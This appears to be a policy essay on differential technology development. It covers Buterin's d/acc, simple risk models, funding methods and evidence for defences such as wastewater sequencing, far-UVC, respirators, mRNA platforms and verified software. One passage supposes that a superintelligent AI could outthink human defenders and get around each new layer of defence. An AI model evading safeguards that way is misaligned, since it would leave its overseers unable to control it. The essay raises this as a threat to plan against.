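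Sandbrink and colleagues say that steering technological development works only if people can anticipate a technology's effects and change when it arrives relative to others. They conclude that both are "sometimes viable". Sandberg adds that a protective technology should act directly on the problem, that people should be able to agree on whether it works, and that it should build on something that already exists. A completely new tool may take too long to develop.

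The paper's claims became more cautious over time. The original version called differential technology development a "principle", but a later revision described it as one lens for generating options, which people should then assess more broadly. The paper was published in a journal in 2024 under a new title, *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, presented his own version of differential technology development in the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). Fortune (2023) describes the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted technology to advance with few restraints. Buterin calls his philosophy "d/acc", for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential acceleration. He describes it to effective altruists as a rebranding of differential technology development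 with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

This emphasis rules out some of Bostrom's candidates. In 2002 he listed surveillance among the technologies to pursue vigorously, because it would help governments enforce rules. Buterin fears that whoever controls the surveillance will become a danger too. He prefers defences that work without a central authority, such as cleaner indoor air and vaccines that local clinics could make from open instructions. He argues that free societies do better where defence is easy, and credits Switzerland's mountains with helping it keep its decentralised government. Switzerland alone is weak evidence, since plenty of mountainous countries have had dictators.

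Buterin was also less willing than Bostrom to delay dangerous technologies. Bostrom wanted to delay them as well as speed up protective ones. In 2023 Buterin accepted that society should discourage technologies that favour attackers, but he was "very uneasy" about arguments for slowing progress, and most of his proposals were for things to build. He argued that delays lead to deaths and that a slowdown in one field can hold back others.

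AI safety researchers objected that this might be enough if powerful AI were fifty years away, but not if general AI arrived within three years and superintelligence three years later. Buterin (2025), in *Vitalik's new article*, found this the most compelling criticism and admitted he had proposed no specific way to slow harmful work. He now suggests making people, especially users, legally liable for harm from AI. If liability proved too weak, he would favour a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He remains wary of ordinary regulation, partly because governments usually exempt their armed forces, which he considers the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe. He is therefore closer to Bostrom than he was, but still treats slowing down as a last resort.

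Past bans partly support his view. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it and a single authority can enforce the rules. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them has stayed low. But the US government largely failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s, because anyone could copy the code. The most advanced AI models need huge data centres, which makes a ban easier to enforce, but a great many people want them.

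### What a year is worth

A simple model helps to compare speeding up with slowing down. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year 5 and the defence against it in year 10. The yearly risk of catastrophe is 1% while people are unprotected and 0.2% once they have the defence. Adding up the yearly risks gives 5% through year 10. (Compounding them would give 4.9%, so adding is accurate enough here.)

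| Change | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Risk through year 10 | Saving in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 × 1% = 5.0% | – |
| Defence two years sooner | Year 5 | Year 8 | 3 × 1% + 2 × 0.2% = 3.4% | 1.6 |
| Danger two years later | Year 7 | Year 10 | 3 × 1% = 3.0% | 2.0 |
| Both of these | Year 7 | Year 8 | 1 × 1% + 2 × 0.2% = 1.4% | 3.6 |
| Defence two years sooner, but danger one year sooner | Year 4 | Year 8 | 4 × 1% + 2 × 0.2% = 4.4% | 0.6 |

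Delaying the danger saves slightly more because there is no risk at all before it arrives, whereas some risk remains after the defence does. As long as the danger still arrives first, the general rule is:

saving = (u − p) × D − u × A

Here u is the yearly risk without protection, p is the yearly risk with it, D is how many years sooner the defence arrives, and A is how many years sooner the danger arrives. In the last row of the table, research on the defence also helps people who are building the dangerous technology, so the reduction in risk shrinks to 0.6 points. The research would do more harm than good if it brought the danger forward by more than 1.6 years.

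The case for delay is much stronger when the defence is poor. If a defence cut the yearly risk only from 1% to 0.8%, a year of delay would be worth five times as much as getting the defence a year sooner. People who want to slow AI down often believe this applies to AI, because they doubt that anyone knows how to defend against a superintelligence.

Delaying a danger reduces risk less if it also delays the defence. Suppose defenders have to study the danger before they can finish their work, so that a two-year delay to the danger pushes the defence back to year 12. The risk through year 12 then falls only from 5.4% to 5.0%. A moratorium therefore helps most if defenders can keep working during it.

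The calculation also leaves out that delaying a dangerous technology postpones its benefits, while many protective technologies are useful straight away. In the main example, a year of faster defence is worth 80% as much as a year of delay even before counting these effects, so they are a strong reason to prefer acceleration where a good defence is possible.

### Six questions for a funder

A funder should start by naming the threat precisely. "Biotechnology" is too broad to rule out any protective technology. If the threat is an engineered virus that spreads through the air before people have symptoms, checking travellers for fever would do little good. The funder also needs a rough idea of how much harm the threat could do, or it may spend heavily on a small problem that is easy to solve.

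The funder should then ask whether the defence has to be ready before the threat appears. Buterin observes that one generation of technology often causes a problem and the next one fixes it, as happened with smog and the ozone layer. A fast pandemic or a self-replicating machine might leave no time for a later fix. Sometimes nobody can make the exact defence in advance, as when a vaccine has to match a virus that doesn't exist yet. In that case, the funder can pay for methods that would let scientists adapt a vaccine quickly.

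Companies will build some defences without a grant. If a company would have brought a defence forward by eighteen months anyway, a grant that brings it forward by two years adds only six months. In the model, the saving from the grant then falls from 1.6 points to 0.4. Sandberg considers it a good sign when work is unglamorous, presumably because fewer people already fund it.

How much extra funding speeds up a technology varies a great deal. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan and Apollo projects probably brought nuclear weapons and the Moon landing forward by at least a decade, but each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a more useful precedent. The price of panels has followed Wright's law, falling by about 20% with each doubling of total shipments. If air cleaners did the same, their price would halve after about three doublings. A funder who ordered enough to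 make total shipments double every year instead of every two years would bring that forward by three years, which would be worth 2.4 percentage points in the model. Money helps less with steps that take a fixed time, such as following patients for a year in a clinical trial.

The funder also has to consider whether the work would help attackers. Vaccine research can teach people how to engineer viruses, for example. Sandbrink (2023), in *Panoptic dual-use management*, suggests that funders score projects for such risks and use the scores as a tiebreaker between borderline proposals. Scientists would then have a reason to propose safer projects, and the funder would give up little merit because the borderline proposals are similarly good. But a tiebreaker wouldn't stop a proposal that is both excellent and very dangerous, so funders need a separate limit for those.

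Finally, people have to use the defence. American officials began requiring code locks on nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but Sandberg recounts that the armed forces resented them and took years to adopt them fully. Officers may have set the codes to a string of zeros. In the model, a defence that engineers finish in year 8 but nobody uses until year 11 counts as arriving in year 11, a year later than if nobody had accelerated it. A funder may do more good by paying for training or installation than by paying for another prototype.

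### Applying the questions to quantum-safe encryption

Sandberg gives quantum-safe encryption as a clear example of differential technology development. Websites and messaging apps rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve many of them, which would break nearly all the current public-key systems that strangers use to set up a secure connection. Sandberg says it would break nearly all current encryption, but methods that rely on a key both sides already share are much harder to break.

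Somebody could record encrypted messages today and read them once a suitable quantum computer is available, so the defence has to be in place well before the computer arrives. Suppose a clinic takes five years to change its encryption, its records must stay secret for 20 years, and such a computer arrives in 15. Records sent just before the change must stay secret until year 25, so an eavesdropper who saved them could read them for the last ten of those years.

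Governments and large companies have strong reasons to develop post-quantum cryptography themselves. NIST began a public competition for algorithms in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. Another general grant for inventing algorithms would probably speed up this work very little.

Money might buy more time if spent on neglected software. Suppose 10,000 clinics rely on a free program that a few volunteers maintain, and $2 million would pay engineers to upgrade it two years sooner, or $100 per clinic for each extra year of protection. The upgrade would give attackers little help. Criminals could hide their messages with it, but they can already use encryption, and the work wouldn't bring quantum computers any closer. But new methods can have flaws of their own. In 2022 researchers used an ordinary computer to break one candidate, SIKE, in about an hour. Engineers can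 reduce this danger by using old and new methods together, so that an attacker has to break both.

New encryption is easy to adopt in browsers and phones, which update themselves, but much harder in satellites and factory equipment, which may stay in use for decades. A funder should therefore pay for upgrades to overlooked systems and leave the algorithms to others. A longtermist might still put the money elsewhere, since broken encryption would cause enormous trouble but would be unlikely to end civilisation by itself.

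### Are the technologies too entangled?

Most candidates are harder to classify than quantum-safe encryption. Nielsen worries that funders are already relying on the category of protective technology, although informed people disagree about what belongs in it. A missile shield protects the country that owns it, but might also encourage that country to strike first by reducing its fear of retaliation. Brain–computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or might help a government control people. Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance, but notes that an army could vaccinate its own side before spreading a disease.

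Nielsen suspects that whether people call a technology protective depends on which danger they are worrying about at the time. His best evidence is Bostrom's 2002 paper, which recommended developing superintelligence early because it could help against other dangers, such as nanotechnology. More people were worrying about nanotechnology in 2002, and few would now call developing superintelligence early protective.

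Buterin replies that unclear cases don't make a principle useless. People disagree about whether taxes reduce freedom, for instance, but still find the idea of freedom useful. Sandberg adds that people who disagree about whether a technology is good often agree about what would make it safer. Nielsen himself accepts that fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft clearly reduce risk.

The objection is strong against labelling whole fields but weaker against assessing individual projects. A funder can ask what a particular brain–computer interface would do, who would control it and how rivals would respond, without deciding whether all such interfaces are protective. Nielsen recommends regular independent evaluations by people with different backgrounds. These would be especially valuable for a missile shield, because its effect depends on what other governments believe about it.

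### Can anyone predict the order?

Even experts can miss a technology's most important use. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist, worked on surfaces that didn't reflect radar. Soviet censors saw no military value in his research and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to help design a stealth bomber. Dates are also hard to predict, as the poor record of long-range forecasts shows.

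Sandberg replies that people can foresee some dangers because they follow from a technology's defining features. Physicists knew that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves steadily or spreads slowly. Sandberg concedes that prediction is hard for general-purpose technologies, which include AI.

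Uncertainty reduces the value of accelerating a defence but doesn't eliminate it. If the danger in the model has a 60% chance of arriving in year 5 and otherwise never arrives, getting the defence two years sooner saves about 1 point instead of 1.6. Funders can also favour defences that are useful whatever happens. Clean air would prevent ordinary flu even if nobody ever engineered a virus. In the original version of *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink and colleagues argued that steering technological development may still help after a harmful technology has begun to spread, when there is less left to predict.

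### Can defence keep up with attack?

An attacker may need to succeed only once. If a defence stops 95% of attacks, the chance that at least one of ten independent attacks gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Improving the defence to 99% cuts this to 10%. But if the attackers' technology becomes cheap enough that there are a hundred attacks, the chance rises to 63% even with the better defence.

Several layers of defence can improve these odds. Two independent layers that each stop 95% of attacks let through one in 400, and the chance that any of ten attacks succeeds falls to about 2.5%. But the layers have to fail for different reasons, because two screening programs that use the same list of dangerous sequences would both miss a virus whose sequence isn't on it.

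Some defences also limit the damage after an attack gets through, so biological defence can succeed without catching every attacker. Suppose each person infected with a new virus passes it to three others. If air filtration halves transmission and masks and isolation cut the remainder by 40%, each person infects 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 others, and the outbreak dies out. Buterin describes something similar in a fictional scenario set in 2042, in which most people follow basic precautions and filters prevent much of the transmission.

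The reply is much less convincing for superintelligent AI. A system that can think faster than the people defending against it might find a way around each new layer, and they might not get a second attempt. Buterin acknowledged in 2023 that the defensive technologies he favoured didn't solve this problem. He proposed connecting human minds more closely to AI, largely through brain–computer interfaces. These may not be ready in time, and Nielsen uses them as an example of an ambiguous technology. People who expect superintelligence within a few years therefore have good reason to work on slowing it down as well.

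### Who gets to choose?

In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object that a small and unrepresentative group is making decisions that affect everyone. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates research on existential risk. This approach combines strong longtermism with total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of well-being, and transhumanism, which values moving beyond present human biology. Kemp also led the 2020 bioengineering scan, so he is not hostile to studying these dangers.

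Cremer and Kemp think this combination of views is rare. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted even consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Most of the field's researchers are in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from very rich donors.

These values can affect which technologies people want to accelerate. Bostrom's early definition of existential catastrophe would include a future in which humanity lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Anyone who accepts this definition has a reason, which most people don't share, to hurry towards powerful AI. Cremer and Kemp also criticise the field's technological determinism. Researchers who assume that every technology will arrive eventually may not seriously consider doing without one. Cremer and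 Kemp also warn of "response risk", the danger that measures against catastrophe will do harm, as mass surveillance could.

Sandberg denies that his argument requires technology to develop by itself, and points out that funding protective work leaves other scientists free to do what they like. That is a good answer for air filters, which people with many different values would welcome, but people can't opt out of surveillance or of an organism that spreads through the environment.

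Buterin proposes spreading power more widely. In all nine online polls he ran in 2023, most respondents preferred delaying highly advanced AI by ten years to letting one group monopolise it. The polls were small and anyone could answer, so they don't establish what the public thinks. Decentralised technology can still be funded undemocratically. Buterin's biodefence fund, Balvi, grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall and requires its projects to be open source, but the public had no vote on which ones it chose.

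Having many funders makes a good project more likely to be funded, because one funder can support it even if others fail to see its value. If five funders each have an independent 30% chance of recognising a valuable defence, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Sandberg sees this as the fortunate side of the unilateralist's curse, but having many funders also raises the chance that one of them funds a harmful project that looks like a defence.

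Funders should therefore be free to act alone on defences that people can refuse or remove, but not on irreversible ones. For example, scientists have proposed vaccines that would spread by themselves through wild animals. Such a vaccine could cross borders, and nobody could recall it. Before anyone released one, its backers should publish their answers to the six questions, pay independent scientists to challenge those answers, and get the consent of the countries it could reach. Citizens' panels in those countries could advise on how much risk is acceptable, since experts have no special right to decide that.

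## Protective technologies under development and the evidence for them

Most defences that funders support are less contentious than self-spreading vaccines. People can switch off an air filter or take off a mask, and several of these technologies are already on sale. The evidence that they would stop a catastrophe is patchy, partly because nobody can test them against a new pandemic before one starts.

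### Sequencing to detect unknown pathogens

A standard PCR test uses probes that bind to the genetic material of a chosen pathogen, so it can miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads short fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater or a batch of nasal swabs. Software then flags fragments that look dangerous, unfamiliar or engineered.

The largest public set of untargeted sequencing data from wastewater comes from CASPER, an American network that includes SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) covers 1,206 samples from 27 sites serving 13 million people. The amounts of COVID-19 and flu virus followed trends in clinical data, and the network detected H5N1 bird flu during the first outbreaks in dairy cattle. But a review on PREreview describes another study, of 78 weekly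 samples, in which sequencing counts explained less than half the variation in measurements of the COVID-19 virus made with PCR, an older method.

It is harder to say how large an outbreak would be before anyone saw it. The number of fragments, or "reads", that a virus contributes is:

expected reads = total reads × share of reads from the virus

Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, used earlier studies to estimate the share of wastewater sequencing reads that come from a virus. When 1% of people caught COVID-19 in a week, the virus's share ranged from 3.8 × 10^-10 to 2.4 × 10^-7, depending on the study. In a billion reads, about what CASPER collects per sample, a laboratory with the highest share would expect 240 reads from the virus, and one with the lowest would probably see none. Differences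 in sewers and laboratory methods probably explain much of the gap.

Grimm and colleagues then calculated what a site would have to spend each year to collect 100 reads from a new virus by the time a given share of people had caught it.

| Virus resembles | Cost if 1% have caught it | Cost if 0.01% have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Norovirus | $52,200–141,000 | $141,000–5.9 million |
| COVID-19 virus | $144,000–11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
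| COVID-19 virus, with targeted probes | $69,100–101,000 | $69,100–287,000 |

The probes in the last row pull chosen viruses out of the sample before sequencing. They make detection far cheaper but may make it less sensitive to viruses they don't target. In *Testing wastewater for public health*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) therefore proposes combining targeted and untargeted sequencing.

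SecureBio (2026) reports that CASPER once detected measles when only one person in a population of more than a million had it, but acknowledges that it hasn't counted the cases the network missed. A better test is to add a known amount of something to a sewer and see whether the laboratory finds it. *Metagenomic analysis of sewage for surveillance of bacterial pathogens* reports such a test, using a harmless bacterium as a stand-in for diarrhoeal disease. The researchers found the bacterium on both days they tried, though the method was three to four times as sensitive on the second day. Researchers should repeat this test with engineered but harmless viral particles, without telling the analysts when to expect them.

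Results also have to arrive quickly. If infections double every three days, an outbreak grows 25-fold while a laboratory takes 14 days to report, but only doubles if the laboratory takes three. Cutting the delay to three days therefore helps about as much as making the test 13 times more sensitive. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* announces a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation to attempt three-day reporting within a year. CASPER's best time by March 2026 was seven days. SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models for biological dangers, so the grant creates a conflict of interest. SecureBio says the two teams have separate leaders and budgets, and that the grant doesn't restrict what anyone there can publish.

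Sequencing has become affordable. In 2025 SecureBio's detection team, then called NAO, estimated the price at less than $1,000 per billion read pairs, an eighth of the team's estimate two years earlier. At that price, meeting SecureBio's target of 80 billion read pairs a week would cost up to about $4 million a year, excluding staff and transport. Coefficient Giving has been one of the main funders of this work.

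Covering a country would cost more. Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes an American system costing up to $100 million a year. Swabbing travellers at 20 airports would take $44 million of this, and in his simulations it would detect a new respiratory virus before one traveller in 6,700 had caught it. Sampling aircraft wastewater at six airports would cost $10 million and detect a different set of pathogens before they reached one traveller in 2,500. Blair and Hague propose a British pilot at three airports for about £6 million a year, or £200 a sample.

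Grimm worked for the team developing the technology, so an outside comparison is useful. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) modelled three ways of finding a virus like the original COVID-19 strain in a military population. Continuous environmental sampling worked better than wearable sensors or symptom monitoring, but its advantage shrank if the virus spread very fast or made nearly everyone visibly ill. Sequencing would therefore help most against a virus that spreads for a long time before people feel sick, such as a faster-spreading version of HIV. Demarsh and colleagues recommend a limited deployment because real-world performance is so uncertain.

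A reliable alarm is useless if officials don't know how to respond to it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) asks who would decide whether a strange sequence is contamination or the next pandemic, and who would have the authority to act. Governments can settle both questions cheaply in advance with a trigger rule. They should also think carefully before publishing the system's exact blind spots, because an attacker could use them to design a virus that avoids detection.

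### Far-UVC light and air filters

An air purifier with a HEPA filter traps airborne particles. Germicidal ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of microbes, but conventional wavelengths can burn skin and eyes, so manufacturers enclose the lamps or aim them away from people. Far-UVC light has a shorter wavelength, around 222 nanometres, and barely penetrates living tissue. Building managers could therefore shine it directly into occupied rooms, within exposure limits.

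A simple model shows what these devices should achieve. Suppose ventilation clears the air a times an hour and the device adds the equivalent of b more. If the air mixes well, the device cuts the concentration of virus by:

b ÷ (a + b)

A Canadian trial record, *Far-UVC Light Devices in Long-term Care Facilities to Reduce Infections (UVCinLTCs)*, cites laboratory results in which permitted doses of far-UVC inactivated 90% of airborne human coronaviruses in eight minutes. That rate is equivalent to about 17 air changes an hour, and would cut the concentration of virus by 94% in a room with one air change an hour from ventilation. In 2024, Manuela Buonanno and colleagues at Columbia University reported that far-UVC reduced infectious mouse norovirus by more than 99% in the air of a room where staff cleaned mouse cages.

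Researchers have struggled to show in trials that cleaner air reduces infections, though it should. CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* reports on a British trial that compared 48 care homes given HEPA purifiers with 47 homes without them. The researchers found no evidence that the purifiers reduced winter respiratory infections. However, staff mostly ran the machines on the lowest setting to reduce noise, and the researchers counted a home as compliant if its purifiers were in use 20% of the time. Two outside experts calculated that the purifiers provided only one or two air changes an hour, while American health officials recommend five.

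With one air change an hour from ventilation and 1.5 from a purifier, the model predicts a 60% cut while the purifier is on. If the purifier runs a fifth of the time, the average cut is 12%. The trial is good evidence that handing out purifiers to busy care homes doesn't work, but it is weak evidence about the effect of clean air itself.

*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, by Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, reports an Australian trial of conventional germicidal ultraviolet appliances in the shared areas of four care homes. The researchers divided each home into two zones and switched the appliances on in one zone at a time, for six weeks per cycle. Over seven cycles, they recorded 3.81 infections per zone per cycle with the appliances on and 4.17 with them off. This is a 9% reduction, but the result was compatible with anything from a 23%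 reduction to a 9% increase.

A second analysis, which the researchers chose after the trial had run much longer than planned, found a statistically significant 12.2% reduction in weekly infections. *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care* (Shoubridge and Rogers, 2026) emphasises this more favourable result. The original analysis deserves more weight, because researchers who choose a method after seeing how a trial unfolded have more chances to find an effect. But the researchers had planned the trial to detect a 50% reduction, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Residents also spent time in bedrooms with no appliances.

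Neither trial used far-UVC. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, by Nix, Meeker and colleagues, describes the design of a far-UVC trial in Canadian care homes, and Research Nova Scotia (2023) added $1.1 million to the trial's funding. Far-UVC needs this kind of evidence most. Companies already sell the lamps, but the lamps are still expensive. The light also produces some ozone, so rooms still need ventilation. Attackers have no obvious use for far-UVC.

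### Reusable respirators

A respirator seals against the face and filters the air the wearer inhales, so it should work against any airborne pathogen, including one nobody has identified. The disposable N95 is a familiar example. An elastomeric respirator has replaceable filters and a flexible rubber or silicone facepiece that the wearer can clean and reuse for years.

Reusable respirators would make stockpiling much easier. Early in 2020, American officials estimated that the country might need 3.5 billion masks in a severe year-long pandemic, while the national stockpile held about 12 million N95s. If a worker used one $1 disposable respirator a day for six months, the total cost would be about $180, whereas an elastomeric respirator with spare filters might cost $40. At that price, equipping ten million essential workers with elastomeric respirators would cost $400 million.

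An N95 respirator must stop at least 95% of test particles in the laboratory, but evidence from workplaces is less encouraging. In a 2019 trial of 2,862 American health workers, Lewis Radonovich and colleagues found laboratory-confirmed flu in 8.2% of those wearing N95s and 7.2% of those wearing medical masks. The difference wasn't statistically significant. The workers wore their respirators or masks only near patients, so they could have caught flu at home or in the canteen. People would have more reason to keep respirators on in a deadly pandemic, but nobody has tested how well millions of untrained workers would do it.

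Elastomeric respirators are ready, and the main obstacles are comfort, fit and money for storage. They muffle speech and need cleaning. Employers have little reason to store equipment for an emergency that may be decades away, so governments are the natural buyers. Governments should issue some respirators to staff for routine use, because people who first try one on during a pandemic may fit it badly.

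### Fast vaccine platforms

A vaccine platform lets a manufacturer keep most of its production process and change only the part of the vaccine that is specific to the virus. In an mRNA vaccine, this part is the genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a viral protein, which the immune system learns to recognise.

The COVID-19 pandemic showed how fast researchers can develop a vaccine. The American company Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. In the main trial, 11 people in the vaccinated group fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 185 in a placebo group of about the same size, an efficacy of 94%. But regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines only in December, because tests on tens of thousands of people take months. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI),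 which governments and foundations fund, wants to have vaccines ready for authorisation within 100 days of a threat being identified.

Developing an mRNA vaccine will be difficult for an unfamiliar virus. Before COVID-19, scientists had already studied related coronaviruses and knew which protein to target. Even with a known target, an mRNA vaccine may not work well, and the German company CureVac's vaccine against COVID-19 was only 48% effective. After four decades of research, there is still no vaccine against HIV.

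Factories are another obstacle because they decay when unused. Blair and Hague propose modular plants that make ordinary products in normal times and switch to vaccines in an emergency. Political support can also disappear. In August 2025 the US health department said it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

### Giving defenders AI first

An AI model that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it, so it matters who gets access first. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted cybersecurity partners, through Project Glasswing. Teran reports that the model could find previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI restricted the public version of GPT-6 Astra and plans to offer wider access with looser safeguards through its Daybreak programme.

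A head start helps defenders only if people install the fixes. Suppose defenders have three months before attackers get an equally capable model, and spend the first month finding and fixing a flaw. If half the remaining users install the fix each month, 25% are still exposed when the attackers get their model. If three-quarters install it each month, about 6% are. Hospitals and factories often update slowly because they can't easily stop their machines, so they may need outside help.

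The head start may also be shorter than planned. Teran mentions reports that people gained unauthorised access to Mythos within days of the announcement. She gives no figures on how many flaws Glasswing's partners have fixed, and a count of flaws found would not be enough to judge the programme. The companies should publish how many serious flaws their partners fixed, how long users took to install the fixes, and whether attackers exploited the flaws before then.

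A contest run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, provides some independent evidence that AI can do the technical part. AI systems had to find and repair flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, they found 54 flaws planted by the organisers, and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Models have improved a great deal since then, which also helps attackers.

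### Software with mathematical proofs

Programmers can use formal verification to prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, instead of searching for them one at a time. They write down exactly what the program should do, then construct a proof that it does this, and a computer checks the proof line by line.

In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah reported that they had tested compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, on randomly generated code and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. In CompCert, a compiler with a formally verified core, they found errors only in the unverified parts, even after six years of processor time. This is strong evidence for formal verification because the testers hadn't built CompCert and were trying to break it.

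The main obstacle to proving software correct is the labour required. In 2009 an Australian team proved the correctness of seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took around 20 person-years. At that rate, a program of ten million lines would take about 23,000 person-years. AI could greatly reduce this work, and it wouldn't have to be trustworthy, because the proof checker rejects faulty proofs regardless of their source. In 2024 ARIA, a British public research agency, began a £59 million programme to combine AI with mathematical guarantees of safety.

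A proof covers only what the programmers specified. They may forget a requirement, or assume that the hardware works when it doesn't. Verification therefore suits small, critical components, such as the code that separates a medical device's controls from its internet connection. Criminals could also use verified software, but defenders would get most of the benefit because they have far more systems to protect.

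### AI for forecasting and checking claims

Governments might respond to threats sooner if AI gave them better forecasts. In a 2024 paper, Danny Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched the news and estimated probabilities for questions from forecasting platforms. Its Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd (lower is better). Current models are much more capable, so this result probably understates what AI can do now. But the questions came with clear wording and a deadline. The AI systems in the *BackTrend* test did badly when they had to find the important developments themselves, which is closer to horizon scanning.

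Matthew DeVerna and colleagues tested AI fact-checking in 2024 by showing people news headlines with assessments from ChatGPT. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its assessments didn't make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly labelled a true headline as false, people believed the headline less. A more accurate model would make fewer such mistakes, but people would still need to know when to trust it.

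These tools are cheap and ready to use, but evidence on how they affect decisions is missing. A ministry could test this by giving AI forecasts to a random half of its teams and comparing the two groups' decisions a year later. It should also bear in mind that a model that can persuade people to drop a false belief can probably persuade them to adopt one.

### Ways to speed up a defence

Funders can reduce a developer's costs, increase the reward for success, or remove delays.

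| Method | How it speeds up work | Example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Pays for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed | The OpenAI Foundation's money for faster pathogen detection | The funder pays even if the work fails |
| Prize | Rewards whoever meets a goal | $4 million for the winner of DARPA's contest | Small teams may be unable to pay their costs upfront |
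| Advance purchase commitment | Guarantees a buyer for a product that doesn't exist yet | American orders for COVID-19 vaccines | The buyer commits to something that a rival soon improves on |
| Public research agency | Employs specialists to choose and manage risky projects | DARPA's early support for mRNA vaccines | Politicians cut its budget between crises |
| Early regulatory review | Lets regulators examine results as they arrive | Rolling reviews of COVID-19 vaccines | Rare side effects may appear only later |

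Public money helped Moderna deliver its COVID-19 vaccine sooner. DARPA awarded the company up to $25 million in 2013, when mRNA vaccines were still unproven. In 2020 the US government committed about $955 million to developing the vaccine, then ordered 100 million doses for around $1.5 billion while the main trial was still under way. Companies normally wait for trial results before they pay for mass production, but Moderna, which had never sold a product, produced doses during the trial and shipped them within days of authorisation in December. The doses would not have been ready so soon if production had started after the trial. Moderna also raised money from investors, so nobody can say exactly how many months the public money saved.

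A purchase order can be enough incentive for a large company to develop a vaccine. Pfizer turned down American development money for its COVID-19 vaccine but accepted a $1.95 billion order that the government would pay for only if regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it.

Paying for vaccine production early is worthwhile even if the vaccine may fail. Blair and Hague say COVID-19 cost Britain at least £310 billion, or roughly £13 billion a month spread over two years. If a £500 million factory has a 50% chance of being useless because the vaccine doesn't work, the expected waste is £250 million. If a working vaccine would prevent a tenth of the monthly losses, getting it six months sooner would save £7.8 billion. After allowing for the chance of failure, the expected saving is £3.9 billion, more than 15 times the expected waste.

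Europe and Britain are trying to copy parts of the American system. Ginkgo Biosecurity's *We're partnering with HaDEA in an up to EUR24 million consortium project* describes European Union funding for sequencing tests that doctors could use at the bedside. Blair and Hague want a British accelerator for biosecurity research, modelled partly on a programme within BARDA, the American agency that funds emergency medicines.

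These methods work best when the buyer can define success. For air cleaning, a government could pay suppliers for each occupied room in which independent inspectors measured five extra air changes an hour over a whole winter, instead of for each machine delivered. Suppliers would then have a reason to make quieter purifiers, choose the right size and find out why residents switch them off.
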